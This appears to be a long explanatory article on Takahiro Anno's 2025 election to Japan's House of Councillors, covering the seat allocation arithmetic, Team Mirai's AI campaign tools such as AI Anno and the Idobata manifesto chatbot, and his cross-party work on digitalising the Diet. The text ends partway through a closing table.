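# Takahiro Anno's 2025 election to Japan's House of Councillors and his work in parliament

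## Who is Takahiro Anno, and how did his new party win a seat?

Takahiro Anno (born in Tokyo on 1 December 1990) is a Japanese AI engineer, company founder and science-fiction novelist. Since July 2025 he has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. He studied artificial intelligence at the University of Tokyo, graduated in 2014 and joined the Boston Consulting Group in 2015. In 2016 he became head of BEDORE, a company that built automated dialogue systems for businesses, and in 2018 he co-founded MNTSQ, which makes software for handling legal contracts. His novel *Circuit Switcher*, about self-driving cars, won a prize in the Hayakawa SF Contest in 2021 and came out in January 2022.

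Anno entered politics in June 2024 as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo. He finished fifth with 154,638 votes, the most ever for a candidate in their thirties in that contest, although the press had treated him as a fringe candidate and given him little coverage. The volunteers and engineers from that campaign became the core of Team Mirai ("mirai" means "future"), the party he founded on 8 May 2025, ten weeks before the next upper-house election.

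Team Mirai put up 15 candidates, all newcomers, with an average age of 35. Their platform centred on what Anno calls digital democracy, the use of software to let citizens follow, question and shape politics between elections. Their most unusual promise was to spend the state subsidy for parties, if the group qualified for it, on software developers who would build tools to make politics more transparent. This "Nagatacho Engineer Team" was named after Tokyo's parliamentary district. The manifesto stayed open to changes that readers proposed through an AI system, and the party adopted 192 of 8,559 proposals outright, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), a set of notes from two days after the vote. The 2026 manifesto also offered parents an income-tax cut that grows with the number of children, and prioritised lower social insurance premiums over a consumption tax cut.

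On 17 June, before the campaign opened, Anno asked whether public insurance should cover relief medicine for asthma patients who take no preventive treatment. This drew heavy criticism, much of it about the party's lack of medical expertise. He apologised on 25 June, writing that he had never meant to make patients uneasy.

### Two ballots

The House of Councillors has 248 members, who serve six-year terms, and voters fill half the seats every three years. On 20 July 2025 voters filled 125 seats: 74 regular district seats, one vacant Tokyo seat and 50 seats from national party lists. Most of the 45 districts are single prefectures. A new party has little hope in the 32 districts that elect one member each, and even Tokyo, the largest district, normally elects only six at a time.

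Each voter therefore casts two ballots. On the district ballot, the voter writes a candidate's name. On the list ballot, the voter writes either a party's name or the name of one person on a party's list, and a vote for the person also counts for the party. Writing more than that can invalidate the ballot. Officials in Niihama, a city in western Japan, rejected two list ballots for naming more than one candidate or party and eight for pairing a candidate with a party other than the candidate's own, according to *参議院比例代表選出議員選挙*, the city's report on the list election.

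A new group must also qualify to present a national list. Under Japan's election law, a group with fewer than five Diet members and no recent national result of at least 2% of the vote must field at least ten candidates across the national list and the districts. Team Mirai had three people on its list (Anno, Satoshi Takayama and Eitaro Suda) and twelve in the districts, so it needed district candidates to reach the minimum, even if none of them won.

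All twelve district candidates lost. Together they took 956,674 votes, 1.62% of the district total, according to *第２７回参議院議員通常選挙結果調*, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' return for the 27th regular upper-house election. Yuya Mineshima, who stood in Tokyo, received the most with 250,539, less than half of the 517,885 that won the last seat there.

### How 1.5 million votes became one seat

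On the list ballot Team Mirai did better. Voters wrote the party's name 1,264,591 times and the name of one of its candidates about 253,299 times, which makes 1,517,890 votes, or 2.56%. That put it tenth among 16 lists. (The ministry's totals run to three decimal places, because officials divide an ambiguous paper among the names it could fit. The Constitutional Democratic Party and the Democratic Party for the People had both registered the same short name, "Minshuto", so there were plenty of those.)

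Japan uses the D'Hondt method to turn list votes into seats. Officials divide each list's total by one, two, three and so on, then rank the results from all the lists together. The 50 largest each win a seat. A party's total divided by three is the number of votes it would have per seat if it held three seats, so the next seat always goes to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it.

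The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main governing party, had 12,808,307 votes and took the first seat. Three other parties had undivided totals above half the LDP's total, or 6,404,153, so they took the next three seats before the LDP received its second. The rows below come from the ministry's allocation table, with fractions rounded. The last two places follow from ranking the losing quotients in the same way.

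| Place in ranking | List | Total divided by | Quotient | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liberal Democratic Party | 1 | 12,808,307 | Yes |
| 5 | Liberal Democratic Party | 2 | 6,404,153 | Yes |
| 31 | Team Mirai | 1 | 1,517,890 | Yes |
| 44 | Social Democratic Party | 1 | 1,217,823 | Yes |
| 49 | Sanseito | 7 | 1,060,722 | Yes |
| 50 | Constitutional Democratic Party | 7 | 1,056,780 | Yes |
| 51 | Komeito | 5 | 1,042,114 | No |
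| 69 | Team Mirai | 2 | 758,945 | No |

The lowest winning quotient was thus 1,056,780. Team Mirai's undivided total easily exceeded it and won the 31st of the 50 seats, but half its total, 758,945, was far too low to win another. If every other list's vote had stayed the same, the party would have needed about 2,113,600 votes for a second seat, some 596,000 more than the 1.5 million it received.

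Team Mirai's one seat was fairly safe. The party could have received about 475,000 fewer votes and still stayed ahead of the highest losing quotient, which belonged to Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner.

### Why the seat went to Anno

Within a list, the seats go to the candidates with the most personal votes. A party can exempt people from this contest by reserving places for them at the top, as the LDP did for two of its candidates, but Team Mirai left all three of its own to the voters. Anno received 239,349 personal votes, Takayama 8,823 and Suda 5,127. (Takayama and Suda both reached the lower house in 2026.)

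Those personal votes made up about 17% of the list's total. The other 83% of Team Mirai's supporters wrote the party's name. Nationally, a slightly larger share of list voters, 21%, named a person. The difference doesn't suggest much indifference to Anno, who had founded the party ten weeks earlier and was its public face. He was likely to come first on a list of three, so a supporter who wanted him in the Diet had little reason to care which name to write. The count therefore cannot separate support for Anno from support for the party's programme.

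A popular candidate can still lose if the party's list gets too few votes. Satoshi Hamada, a sitting member from the NHK Party, a small party named after the public broadcaster, drew 335,462 personal votes, nearly 100,000 more than Anno, but lost his seat because his party's list received only 682,626 votes in total. Fumiyo Okuda of Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing party, won a seat with 25,454 personal votes. Anno's seat depended far more on the 1.26 million votes for "Team Mirai" or its short form, "Mirai", than on the 239,349 cast for him by name.

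### From political group to legal party

Under Article 2 of Japan's Political Party Subsidies Act, a political group counts as a party if it has at least five Diet members. A smaller group needs at least one Diet member who does not belong to another party, as well as at least 2% of the valid votes in a recent national election, so a seat alone is not enough. The intergovernmental body International IDEA quotes the article in *What are the eligibility criteria for political parties to receive public funding?*

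A party can reach the 2% in any one of several votes. Saitama prefecture's guide to the Act, *政党助成法関係事務*, lists them as the district and proportional votes in the last lower-house election and in each of the last two upper-house elections. Team Mirai won only 1.62% of the district vote, but its 2.56% of the proportional vote, together with Anno's seat, was enough to pass the test.

For a group of Team Mirai's size, legal party status was harder to win than a seat. It required 2% of the 59.2 million valid list votes, or about 1,184,000, while the seat required only a little more than Komeito's losing 1,042,114, or roughly 1.8%. A group with a total between those figures would have sent its leader to the Diet without becoming a legal party. Team Mirai passed the 2% threshold by about 334,000 votes, while the Social Democratic Party, whose history goes back to 1945, narrowly passed it with 2.06%.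 A party can qualify on its result in either of the last two upper-house elections, so Team Mirai's 2025 result stays valid until the election due in 2031, provided the party keeps at least one member in the Diet.

The most tangible benefit is a share of the annual party subsidy. The fund is based on 250 yen per resident, or about 31.5 billion yen in all, according to *政党助成制度のあらまし*, the ministry's outline of the system. Each party's share depends on how many Diet members it has and how many votes it won in national elections. *令和７年分政党交付金の交付決定* (2025), the ministry's announcement of that year's grants, lists 13.6 billion yen for the LDP and 172,676,000 yen for the smallest recipient, the Conservative Party of Japan. The ministry made those awards on 1 April, five weeks before Team Mirai existed.

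A qualifying party must register as a legal person before it can receive the subsidy. According to Saitama prefecture, the state may not then attach conditions to the money or restrict its use. A party can therefore spend its share on programmers. The ministry's *政党助成法に基づく政党の届出（令和８年１月１日現在）の概要* (2026) lists the ten parties that had applied for that year's subsidy by January 2026 in order of Diet strength, with Team Mirai last.

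Party status helps at election time too. In lower-house elections, only a party that meets the test can run the same person in a local district and on a proportional list, so a candidate who loses the district may still win a seat through the list. Party status also affects news coverage. Japanese newspapers and broadcasters usually group parties without it under the heading *shoha*, or "other groups", as they did with Team Mirai during the 2025 campaign. Being reported under the party's own name was useful to Anno, whose first campaign had struggled to get on television at all, though this benefit can't be quantified as the subsidy can.

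### The wider election

Team Mirai won its seat in an election in which Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's coalition lost its upper house majority. The coalition needed 50 of the seats at stake to keep that majority. *Ishiba’s LDP Coalition Loses Majority in Japan’s Upper House Election* (2025), an analysis on the website Nippon.com, reported that the LDP won 39 and Komeito 8. Together with the seats not up for election, that left the coalition with 122 of 248, three short of a majority. It had already lost its majority in the lower house in October 2024.

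The ministry's figures show large shifts in the vote since the previous upper-house election, in 2022. The LDP's list vote fell from 18.3 million to 12.8 million. The Democratic Party for the People, a centrist opposition party, gained 4.5 million list votes, and Sanseito, a nationalist party, gained 5.7 million on top of the 1.8 million it won in 2022. Turnout rose by more than six points to 58.5%. Team Mirai's 1.5 million votes were modest compared with these swings, but conditions were good for a new party because so many people were changing their vote or returning to the polls.

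Shinji Ishimaru, who had come second in the Tokyo governor's race in which Anno came fifth, also took a new party into the 2025 election, but it won no seats. The list of his party, Saisei no Michi ("Path to Rebirth"), received 524,788 votes, about a third of Team Mirai's total.

Anno's six-year term began on 29 July 2025, when all the newly elected members legally took their seats. Some biographies instead give 1 August, when the Diet opened its first session after the election.

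## How did the campaign use AI, and did it win votes?

Anno first tried the methods of his 2025 campaign when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. According to a report by a councillor in the city of Hamada (浜田市, 2024), Anno's team used AI to sort social media posts, asked for changes to the manifesto on an online board, and trained an AI avatar to explain the policies. This approach is usually called broad listening, which means collecting opinions from far more people than a politician could meet and using AI to sort and summarise them.

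Team Mirai repeated these steps on a much larger scale in 2025. Voters put tens of thousands of questions and proposals to its AI tools, but there is little evidence that the tools themselves won many votes.

### AI Anno

The 2024 avatar used Anno's manifesto to answer 8,600 questions during a seventeen-day livestream, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, interviewed Anno in November 2025. The avatar's successor, AI Anno, also answered voters' policy questions in Anno's place, this time for the new party.

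Voters could reach AI Anno online or by telephone. Team Mirai printed the number in its entry in the official election bulletin for Mie prefecture, with a note that AI Anno was taking questions. Officials deliver the bulletin to households, so the number also reached people who never look at social media.

AI Anno gave 24,309 answers, nearly three times as many as in 2024, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*. It drew 271,668 views and 22,141 hours of playback, an average of just under five minutes a view. With about eleven views for every answer, much of the audience was probably watching it answer other people's questions. The telephone line was used much less, with 1,350 calls totalling about 4,425 minutes, a little over three minutes each.

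These figures include every answer, whether or not it was correct. Basing a system's answers on the manifesto, as Anno's team did in 2024, makes it less likely to invent things, but a language model can still misread a text. This manifesto also kept changing while voters were asking about it.

### The talking manifesto

In 2024 Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. That July a user called sumersummer800 proposed adding public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to infants. The user could see the edit accepted into the manifesto after only a day. Anno chose this example when Schneier and Sanders asked him for a meaningful change that had come from the public. (Japan later adopted the policy nationally, which doesn't mean that the idea came from Anno's manifesto.)

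Anyone could do this in principle, but most people have never used GitHub. So for 2025 the team built Idobata, a chatbot whose name roughly means "water-cooler chat". According to the party's manifesto on digital democracy, readers could question the AI and make proposals while chatting with it. A reader with the vaccine idea could ask what the manifesto offered pregnant women and explain in ordinary language what was missing. The chatbot would turn the conversation into an amendment and file it on GitHub as a "pull request", a proposed edit that only the people in charge of the text can accept. The policy team would compare it with related proposals and either merge it into the manifesto or close it, though Anno had the final say.

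Two days after the vote, the party had merged 192 proposals, 159 about policy and 33 about the system. The policy team drew on another 95 while merging related proposals and closed them with a thank-you label. A member of the team wanted to give the public the total of 254 (159 plus 95), because few people outside software know what a merge is. That total counts proposals that shaped policy, so the number of separate changes to the text was smaller.

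Schneier and Sanders published a larger count the following January. They put the total for the first full version of the manifesto at about 9,700 proposals, of which the party accepted 348.

| | 2024 governor's race | 2025, *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* | 2025, Schneier and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 104 | 8,559 | about 9,700 |
| Accepted directly | 85 | 192 | 348 |
| Share accepted | 82% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

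According to the July notes, the party adopted 254 proposals, about three times the 85 it adopted in 2024, but the 254 includes proposals that the team only drew on. Direct merges rose from 85 to 192, while the total number of proposals rose 82-fold.

The share accepted therefore collapsed, from 82% to about 2%. This looks like a party that had stopped listening, but the breakdown in Schneier and Sanders points elsewhere. The chatbot wrote 98% of the proposals, or about 9,500, and the party accepted 190 of those, which is 2%. That leaves roughly 200 proposals that people filed without it, of which the party accepted 158, or about 80%. People who wrote their own edits thus did about as well as in 2024. (The 98% is a rounded figure, so their success rate could be anywhere from 65% to nearly 100%. Some of them may also have been party staff making routine corrections.)

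So the fall came almost entirely from the chatbot, which made proposing a change nearly effortless. Many people will have asked for the same thing, and one edit can answer a dozen of them. But the low rate means that a reader who used the chatbot had only a small chance of changing the manifesto. It also shows that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing proposals. AI had made them easier to write, but it hadn't made anyone quicker at deciding whether a policy was sound, and the 8,559 proposals average more than a hundred a day even when spread over the whole period from the party's founding to the vote.

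### Sorting what people had said

The campaign used a second kind of software to get an overview of all this text. Nishio (2025), the engineer who analysed the data, describes it in *Regular Hearing AI Development*. A language model extracts the points made in each message. The software turns each point into a long list of numbers, chosen so that points with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can then group similar points and show them all on a map, where a dense patch marks a subject that came up often.

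The party's publicity team received analyses of posts on X, and the policy team received analyses of the manifesto proposals. On 12 July, eight days before the vote, Nishio ran the questions that voters had put to AI Anno through the same software to see what interested them. The resulting map was useful for a small party because it covered thousands of questions from people who may never have attended a rally.

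Nishio reported in *AI anna→Public hearing AI* (2025) that the standard instructions used in the first attempt told the model to extract opinions, so it wrongly inferred opinions from questions. For example, someone who asks whether a party supports nuclear power has not said what they think of it. Nishio concluded that each source needed its own instructions: to extract criticisms from the posts on X, perceived problems from the manifesto proposals, and only questions from AI Anno.

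By the end of July the party had 61 of these reports. The public could contribute views, but ordinary supporters couldn't use the screen for making reports, partly because anyone who could log in could also see every unpublished one.

Some of the most ambitious analysis came too late to affect the election. After the vote, Nishio reported using a language model to extract 18,967 perceived problems from 9,688 manifesto proposals, at a cost of about 32 US dollars, or a third of a cent per proposal. Nishio was not fully satisfied with the proposals, and argued in *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025) that the AI should have questioned people more deeply about their problems during their conversations.

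The main limitation is that participants choose themselves, which better software would not change. A large cluster means that a subject came up often among people willing to chat with a political party's AI, and one determined person can add to it many times. Anno acknowledged to Schneier and Sanders that the tools can be biased, both in who uses them and in how the AI represents what people wrote. He said he uses them to find a range of views, not to count votes.

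That rule is sensible, but it gives the staff a lot of discretion. If the number of people asking for something doesn't bind the party, it can adopt only the suggestions it already liked and still call the process participatory. The defence is that someone has to be answerable for a manifesto. Schneier and Sanders stress that the document remained Anno's own, and voters who disliked it knew whom to blame. GitHub also keeps a public record of what the party rejected, which an ordinary policy committee doesn't.

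### Two disputes

Anno's June post about insurance cover for asthma medicine shows a limit of the tools. Collecting thousands of suggestions from the public was no substitute for asking a lung specialist before posting. In his apology, Anno maintained his broader argument that an ageing country faces hard choices about health spending and should direct help to those who need it most.

The other dispute concerned an open-source AI fact-checker for claims on social media. Komeito, then a governing party, had partly adopted it by June 2025. Fact-checking specialists objected that this broke with the non-partisanship their international body requires. They also feared that a governing party's use of such a system could suppress speech. Anno replied that he did not believe it would "directly lead to suppression of speech".

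His answer addresses only part of the objection. A party that runs a fact-checker chooses which claims to check, and it has a reason to start with the ones that hurt it. Even if every verdict is accurate, the results as a whole could still favor the party. Publishing the code lets outsiders see how the software reaches a verdict, but not which claims the party chose not to check.

### Did AI win votes?

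Some commentators have assumed that Anno's use of AI won him votes. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes his 2024 avatar as perhaps the most effective use of a campaign chatbot, citing the 8,600 questions and his fifth place among 56 candidates. We can't tell from either figure how he would have done without the avatar.

The usage figures for 2025 at least put an upper limit on the direct effect. Even if each of AI Anno's 271,668 views came from a different voter who chose Team Mirai only because of what they saw, the party would still have had about 1,246,000 list votes without them. That is well above what it needed for the seat, and above the roughly 1,184,000 it needed for legal party status. Subtracting another vote for every telephone call and every manifesto proposal doesn't change either result. The real effect was surely far smaller, since many views will have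 come from the same people and many viewers must have been supporters already.

This leaves out anyone who heard about the AI second-hand, and the evidence about them is less clear. An exit poll by the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, placed Team Mirai second among Tokyo's independent voters, who support no particular party, a striking result for a group ten weeks old. But the poll doesn't show why they voted that way, and independents are the voters most open to any new party. They also seem to have been more selective in the district race. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Kira receives most support from women and non-affiliated voters in Tokyo* (2025), from an outlet close to the Communist Party, reported exit polling that put the Communist Yoshiko Kira first among them there.

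Yuya Mineshima won 250,539 votes in that race, 3.6% of the total, and finished twelfth among 32 candidates for seven seats, according to the official count by 東京都選挙管理委員会, Tokyo's election commission. His share ranged from 6.9% in Chuo and 6.5% in Chiyoda, both central wards full of offices and expensive flats, to 2.2% in Adachi on the northern edge. People in Adachi could question AI Anno just as easily as people in Chuo, so the availability of the tools can't explain the threefold gap. Who lived in each ward, and what they thought of a party of young engineers, must have mattered more.

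Anno's existing reputation is a more likely explanation for his votes. He received about 86,500 personal list votes in Tokyo, according to the commission's count. That was 36% of his national total, although Tokyo cast only about 12% of the country's votes. His two colleagues on the list, Satoshi Takayama and Eitaro Suda, received 13% and 19% of their personal votes there, so being a Team Mirai candidate evidently doesn't explain Anno's strength in the capital by itself. The obvious explanation is his run for governor the year before, but that campaign was also known for its use of AI, so the effects of his fame and the technology are hard to separate.

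A famous leader was not enough for a new party to do well, however. Shinji Ishimaru had easily beaten Anno in the governor's race, but his party's candidate in Tokyo, Aya Yoshida, received 128,746 votes, about half of Mineshima's total. One difference is that Anno ran on the national list himself and Ishimaru did not.

Although remembered for its chatbots, the campaign also spent heavily on conventional advertising. 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026), a news report on the party's first financial return, found that it spent 40.96 million yen on online advertising in 2025, out of total spending of 186 million. The party paid X 14.4 million yen in two payments on 17 and 19 July, just before the vote on the 20th, though some of the advertisements may have run earlier. Under research, the return lists only 3.4 million yen for systems and servers, but this understates the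 cost of the AI tools because other server fees appear under office supplies and the return doesn't itemise salaries.

Short videos reached far more people than the chatbots. Two days after the election, the party's official YouTube channel had 7.9 million views, 29 times as many as AI Anno, and its Instagram videos had 5.2 million views in thirty days. Longer videos brought in subscribers, and the short ones made more people aware of the party.

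News coverage also improved late in the campaign. Early forecasts gave Team Mirai no chance of a seat, but on 17 July the television network JNN reported that it might win one. Such a forecast can help bring about the result it predicts, because it gives people who like a party but fear wasting their vote a reason to choose it. JNN's report came on the same day as the larger payment to X, so it would be hard to separate their effects even with detailed daily polling.

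The wider mood also favoured newcomers. The largest opposition party did not gain from the governing parties' losses, according to 明るい選挙推進協会 (2026), a foundation that promotes voting. Turnout in Tokyo rose by five points to 61.5%, and by almost twelve points among people aged 25 to 29, according to the election commission's *令和７年７月20日執行参議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要*. Younger voters were an obvious audience for Team Mirai, but they also turned out for other parties. *The Passion Behind the Politics*, an academic's analysis on Nippon.com, compares the devotion of some newer parties' supporters to that of a performer's fans. Its main examples are Sanseito, the Democratic Party for the People and individual politicians such as Ishimaru, so a new movement could inspire that devotion without a tool like Team Mirai's talking manifesto.

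The best argument that AI won votes is therefore that it helped indirectly. It gave Anno something to be known for, and it made his promise to rebuild politics with software believable because voters could try the software. It may also have improved the manifesto, which researchers at Waseda University rated the best of any party's on criteria that included clarity and civic participation. These effects may have won many more votes than the conversations did, or hardly any.

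Ordinary election surveys include too few Team Mirai voters to show whether the campaign's use of AI won votes. *第27回参議院議員通常選挙全国意識調査* (松本 and 前田, 2026) reports on a national postal survey of 3,150 voters. Even if everyone had replied, a representative sample of that size would have included only about 47 Team Mirai voters. The Nippon.com survey had 4,109 respondents, and a representative sample of that size would have included about 60. To learn whether AI changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to ask several hundred Team Mirai voters whether they had used the tools and when they decided how to vote.

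## What has Anno done with the seat?

Anno has one of the 248 votes in the House of Councillors and cannot introduce a bill alone. Under the Diet Act, a member of the upper house needs the support of ten other members to propose a bill, or twenty if it would cost the state money. Anno would therefore have to find at least ten supporters from other parties. He can send the cabinet written questions on his own, and it normally has to answer within seven days.

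He can also question ministers in committee, where the Diet does most of its detailed work. Committees divide speaking time largely by the size of each party's group, so a lone member gets little. On 8 July 2026, Anno used some of his time in the upper house's special committee on digital matters to ask about jobs lost to AI, according to *「AI失業」近未来の日本でも増える恐れに警鐘 チームみらい安野氏が国会で繰り返した「謎」のキーワード* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site J-CAST ニュース.

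Most of what he has achieved has therefore depended either on software, which needs no votes, or on allies in larger parties.

### Software from the party's engineers

In September 2025 Team Mirai announced the Nagatacho Engineer Team, the programmers it had promised to pay from its state subsidy. The team released two products the following month.

The first, Mirai Marumie Political Funds ("marumie" means "in full view"), shows where the party's money comes from and where it goes. The software collects transactions from linked bank accounts and credit cards and draws them as a Sankey diagram, a chart that shows each flow of money as a band, with wider bands for larger sums. Readers can follow the party's finances in near real time.

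That is much faster than the official return. The ministry published Team Mirai's return for 2025 on 27 November 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported, so anyone relying on it had to wait sixteen months to learn what the party spent in July 2025. The largest item was 82.4 million yen in election costs, including 45 million yen for the deposits that candidates must pay to stand.

*Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, an essay on Schneier's website, presents the party's model as using technology to root out corruption. That is a lot to expect of this tool, which covers only the accounts a party chooses to link and misses cash and gifts in kind. A bank record shows the payee, the date and the amount, but not what a donor hoped to get in return. The engineers have published the code so that other parties can use it, but a party with something to hide has good reason not to. The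 official return is slow, but the law requires it and punishes false entries.

The second product, Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Diet"), uses AI to explain bills in plain Japanese and shows how far each has progressed. This helps because many Japanese bills consist of instructions to replace words in an existing law. A reader may learn only that a phrase in the second paragraph will change, while the plain version explains what the change is about. It can't substitute for the bill itself, though, because the AI may simplify the text by omitting a condition that decides who gets a benefit.

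In the autumn of 2026 the party also opened up its own management by publishing its goals for October to December as "objectives and key results", a format common in technology companies. By 30 October it rated four of its 77 headquarters targets as achieved and 44 as on track, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開 10〜12月期の77項目、「達成」4件・「順調」44件* (2026). The offices of its Diet members had set another 97. The party sets and rates its own targets, but outsiders can at least see which ones it misses.

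Anno has also used his engineering skills to challenge a government service, the advice chatbot Govbot, which opened in March 2024 and cost about 540 million yen. Users choose from 17 categories or type a keyword, and Govbot searches a list of questions and answers that ministries wrote in advance. Anno supports the idea of such a service but says that Govbot makes little use of AI and gives a lot of wrong information. According to テレ朝NEWS's *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (2026), he built a rival in about an hour during a livestream in late November 2026, largely by speaking instructions to an AI.

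The demonstration is fair evidence for a design based on a language model, which can handle a question that matches nothing on the ministries' list. It is weaker evidence about cost, because a public service also needs security testing, maintenance and someone to answer for its mistakes, and an hour is not enough for those. A better model also doesn't fix outdated information. One answer about passports, cited in the broadcast, missed a recent change in the fee.

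### The December 2025 budget

Team Mirai is an opposition party but decides how to vote case by case. Its first major test was the supplementary budget of December 2025, an 18.3-trillion-yen package from the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Bonds funded more than 60% of it, according to Jiji Press's *Diet Enacts 18.3-T.-Yen Extra Budget for Stimulus Package* (2025).

By then the LDP had a new coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, and Komeito had gone into opposition. The coalition still had no majority in the upper house. It won over Komeito and the Democratic Party for the People (DPP) by taking up their proposals (Ota and Ifuku, 2025, *Japan Budget Bill Passes as Govt, Ruling Bloc Win Over Opposition Parties*). Team Mirai made its own agreement with the LDP to promote digitalisation before backing the budget. The upper house passed the budget on 16 December.

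The government didn't need Anno's vote. After the July election, the LDP and Komeito together were only three seats short of a majority in the upper house, and the DPP and the Japan Innovation Party brought far more than three. The LDP, which had created a Digital Agency in 2021, could agree to more digitalisation without giving up much and gain another opposition party's support.

Japan Press Weekly's *With supplementary budget passage, DPP and Komeito demonstrate their role* (2025) attacked the opposition parties that helped pass the supplementary budget. It objected that the package expanded the military and did nothing fundamental about rising prices, and it called the DPP and Komeito "supplementary forces" for the coalition. The article did not name Team Mirai, but the complaint also applies to Anno, because he voted for the whole budget and digitalisation was only a small part of it.

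The best defence of Anno's vote for the budget is that he could not have stopped it, and supporting it got him an agreement on the subject he was elected to pursue. The value of that agreement depends on whether the LDP would have done the same things anyway.

### From one seat to twelve

Anno gained his first party colleagues in parliament at the general election of 8 February 2026, when Team Mirai won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. The party had hoped for five. Anno's own seat is in the upper house and was not at stake. Team Mirai received 3,813,749 list votes (6.66%), two and a half times its list vote of the previous July. All 11 seats came from the regional party lists, and the party took 0.28% of the vote in the single-member districts.

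Team Mirai won enough votes for 13 seats, but lost two of them because it had nobody eligible to fill them in the Kinki region, around Osaka and Kyoto. On 3 February, during the campaign, it emerged that the party's top list candidate there had been a sales manager at alt Inc., an AI company whose executives had been arrested over accounting fraud. The party said it had not known, and removed the candidate from the list two days later. The others on the list were also standing in districts, and candidates who do both can take a list seat only if they win at least a tenth of the district vote. None of them did, so the two seats went to the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, and the Japan Innovation Party.

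Team Mirai has 12 of the Diet's 713 seats and still cannot introduce a bill by itself in either house. A lower-house bill needs 20 supporters besides its proposer, or 50 if it costs money, and Anno can't be one of them because he sits in the upper house. Some accounts abroad exaggerate what the party can do. *‘Supercooperation’* (2026), a workshop report from the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme, says that Team Mirai "turns citizens' conversations with AI into law".

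The new members do give the party more chances to speak. On 20 November 2026 Yuya Mineshima, who had lost in Tokyo the year before, had 31 minutes to speak in the lower house's political reform committee. The three parties behind the bill being discussed had between 14 and 16 minutes each, according to the lower house's video archive. The bill's opponents got roughly twice as long as its sponsors, and a small party got as much time as a larger one.

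That bill threatens Team Mirai directly. The LDP, the Japan Innovation Party and the DPP want to cut 31 of the lower house's 176 list seats, the only kind Team Mirai has won there. If Team Mirai lost the same proportion of its seats, it would have about nine instead of 11. The bill would also replace the D'Hondt method with a modified Sainte-Laguë method, which divides each party's votes by odd numbers (three, five, seven) after its first seat. Large parties' totals then shrink faster as they win seats, so each party's share of seats usually comes closer to its share of the vote.

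Anno supports the new method but opposes the cut, which he says would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge, as reported in J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). His party has an obvious interest in that argument, but all four expert witnesses who appeared before the committee also opposed the cut, including those the governing parties had recommended, according to News On Japan's *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Parliamentary Seats*. The lower house passed the bill anyway on 1 December 2026 and sent it to the upper house, where Anno has a vote.

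### A cross-party group on AI and democracy

Anno's most substantial work with other parties began on 15 October 2025, when he and Masaaki Taira of the LDP, then the digital minister, launched a study group on AI and democracy. Their first guest was Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who talked with the members through AI translation. By July 2026 the group had 18 members from seven parties, including both governing parties. Neither the Communists nor Sanseito took part.

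In its founding document, the group said it would consider how to digitise the Diet, how politicians should use AI in their work, and how to deal with deepfakes, election interference on social media and floods of automated comments in public consultations. It promised to make proposals by the end of the year on how the Diet is run.

The group missed that deadline by almost seven months. It completed *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), its recommendations for strengthening the legislature, on 7 July 2026 and delivered them to the presiding officers of both houses on 24 July. Eleven weeks was a short time for seven parties to reach agreement, and a general election followed soon after. The recommendations are also narrower than the founding plan. They cover the Diet's own working methods but not deepfakes or election interference, although the group says it will make further proposals.

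The first of the six parts would bring AI into the offices that support lawmakers. Research staff could use it to summarise documents, and the legislative bureaus, which help members draft bills, could use it to check that the wording is consistent or to prepare likely questions and answers. Staff would use either Gennai, the government's generative AI system, or a separate one built for the Diet. A person would make the final check on the AI's output, and the Diet would keep logs and train users. These precautions matter because a drafting error can end up in a statute, and because the same staff serve every party and have to stay neutral.

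This part also addresses a problem for people building tools like Mirai Gikai. The lower house's website is hard for software to read because it still uses an old Japanese text encoding and staff edit its pages by hand. The group wants a standard encoding and a clearer structure.

The second part would make electronic documents the default. Members now receive large amounts of paper and many faxes. Under the proposals, they would get documents by email or on the Diet's internal network, with paper for those who ask. The public could also go online to read the charts and papers that members hand out in committee. Team Mirai puts the cost of printing gazettes and bills at about 100 million yen a year and thinks the Diet could save some of it.

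The third would allow laptops and tablets, with internet access, in full sittings and committees. In 2019, 40 of 53 chambers in OECD countries allowed devices in both. The group suggests borrowing rules from the British House of Commons, such as keeping devices silent and not reading from a screen at length. The last rule could disappoint Yuichiro Tamaki, the DPP's leader, who has campaigned since January 2019 for the right to read his speeches from a tablet.

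Remote attendance, the fourth part, is the most difficult legally. Article 56 of the constitution, written long before anyone could attend by video, says that a house can act only if a third of its members are present. In March 2022 the lower house's constitution commission concluded that "present" could include online attendance in exceptional cases such as an emergency. The group would extend this to members kept away for reasons such as childbirth, childcare, illness or disability, and would consider letting them vote. It asks only that the Diet start studying the question soon. The Diet would need to confirm who was on the screen and that nobody out of view was telling them what to say. It would also need a rule for when the connection fails during a vote.

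The fifth part would put screens in the chambers to show charts and how much time members have left. Staff currently give members the time on slips of paper. The sixth is a set of smaller changes, of which electronic petitions would matter most to the public. People of any age or nationality may petition the Diet, but only on paper, normally with a handwritten name, and only through a member who agrees to present the petition. The group wants to change the law so that people can sign electronically with their national identity card instead of on paper. It does not propose removing the need for a sponsoring member.

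### What the Diet has taken up

The proposals quickly reached a body that could act on them. On 8 October 2026, a lower-house subcommittee on Diet reform met for the first time since December 2022, and its chairman, Tetsushi Sakamoto of the LDP, handed out the group's recommendations. The subcommittee settled on three agenda items, all of which appear in the recommendations, according to 日本時事新聞's *国会改革の小委、首相の国会出席は議題に並ばず 5回128分のうち114分は会議録に発言載らず* (2026).

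| Recommendation | Position in the lower house, early December 2026 |
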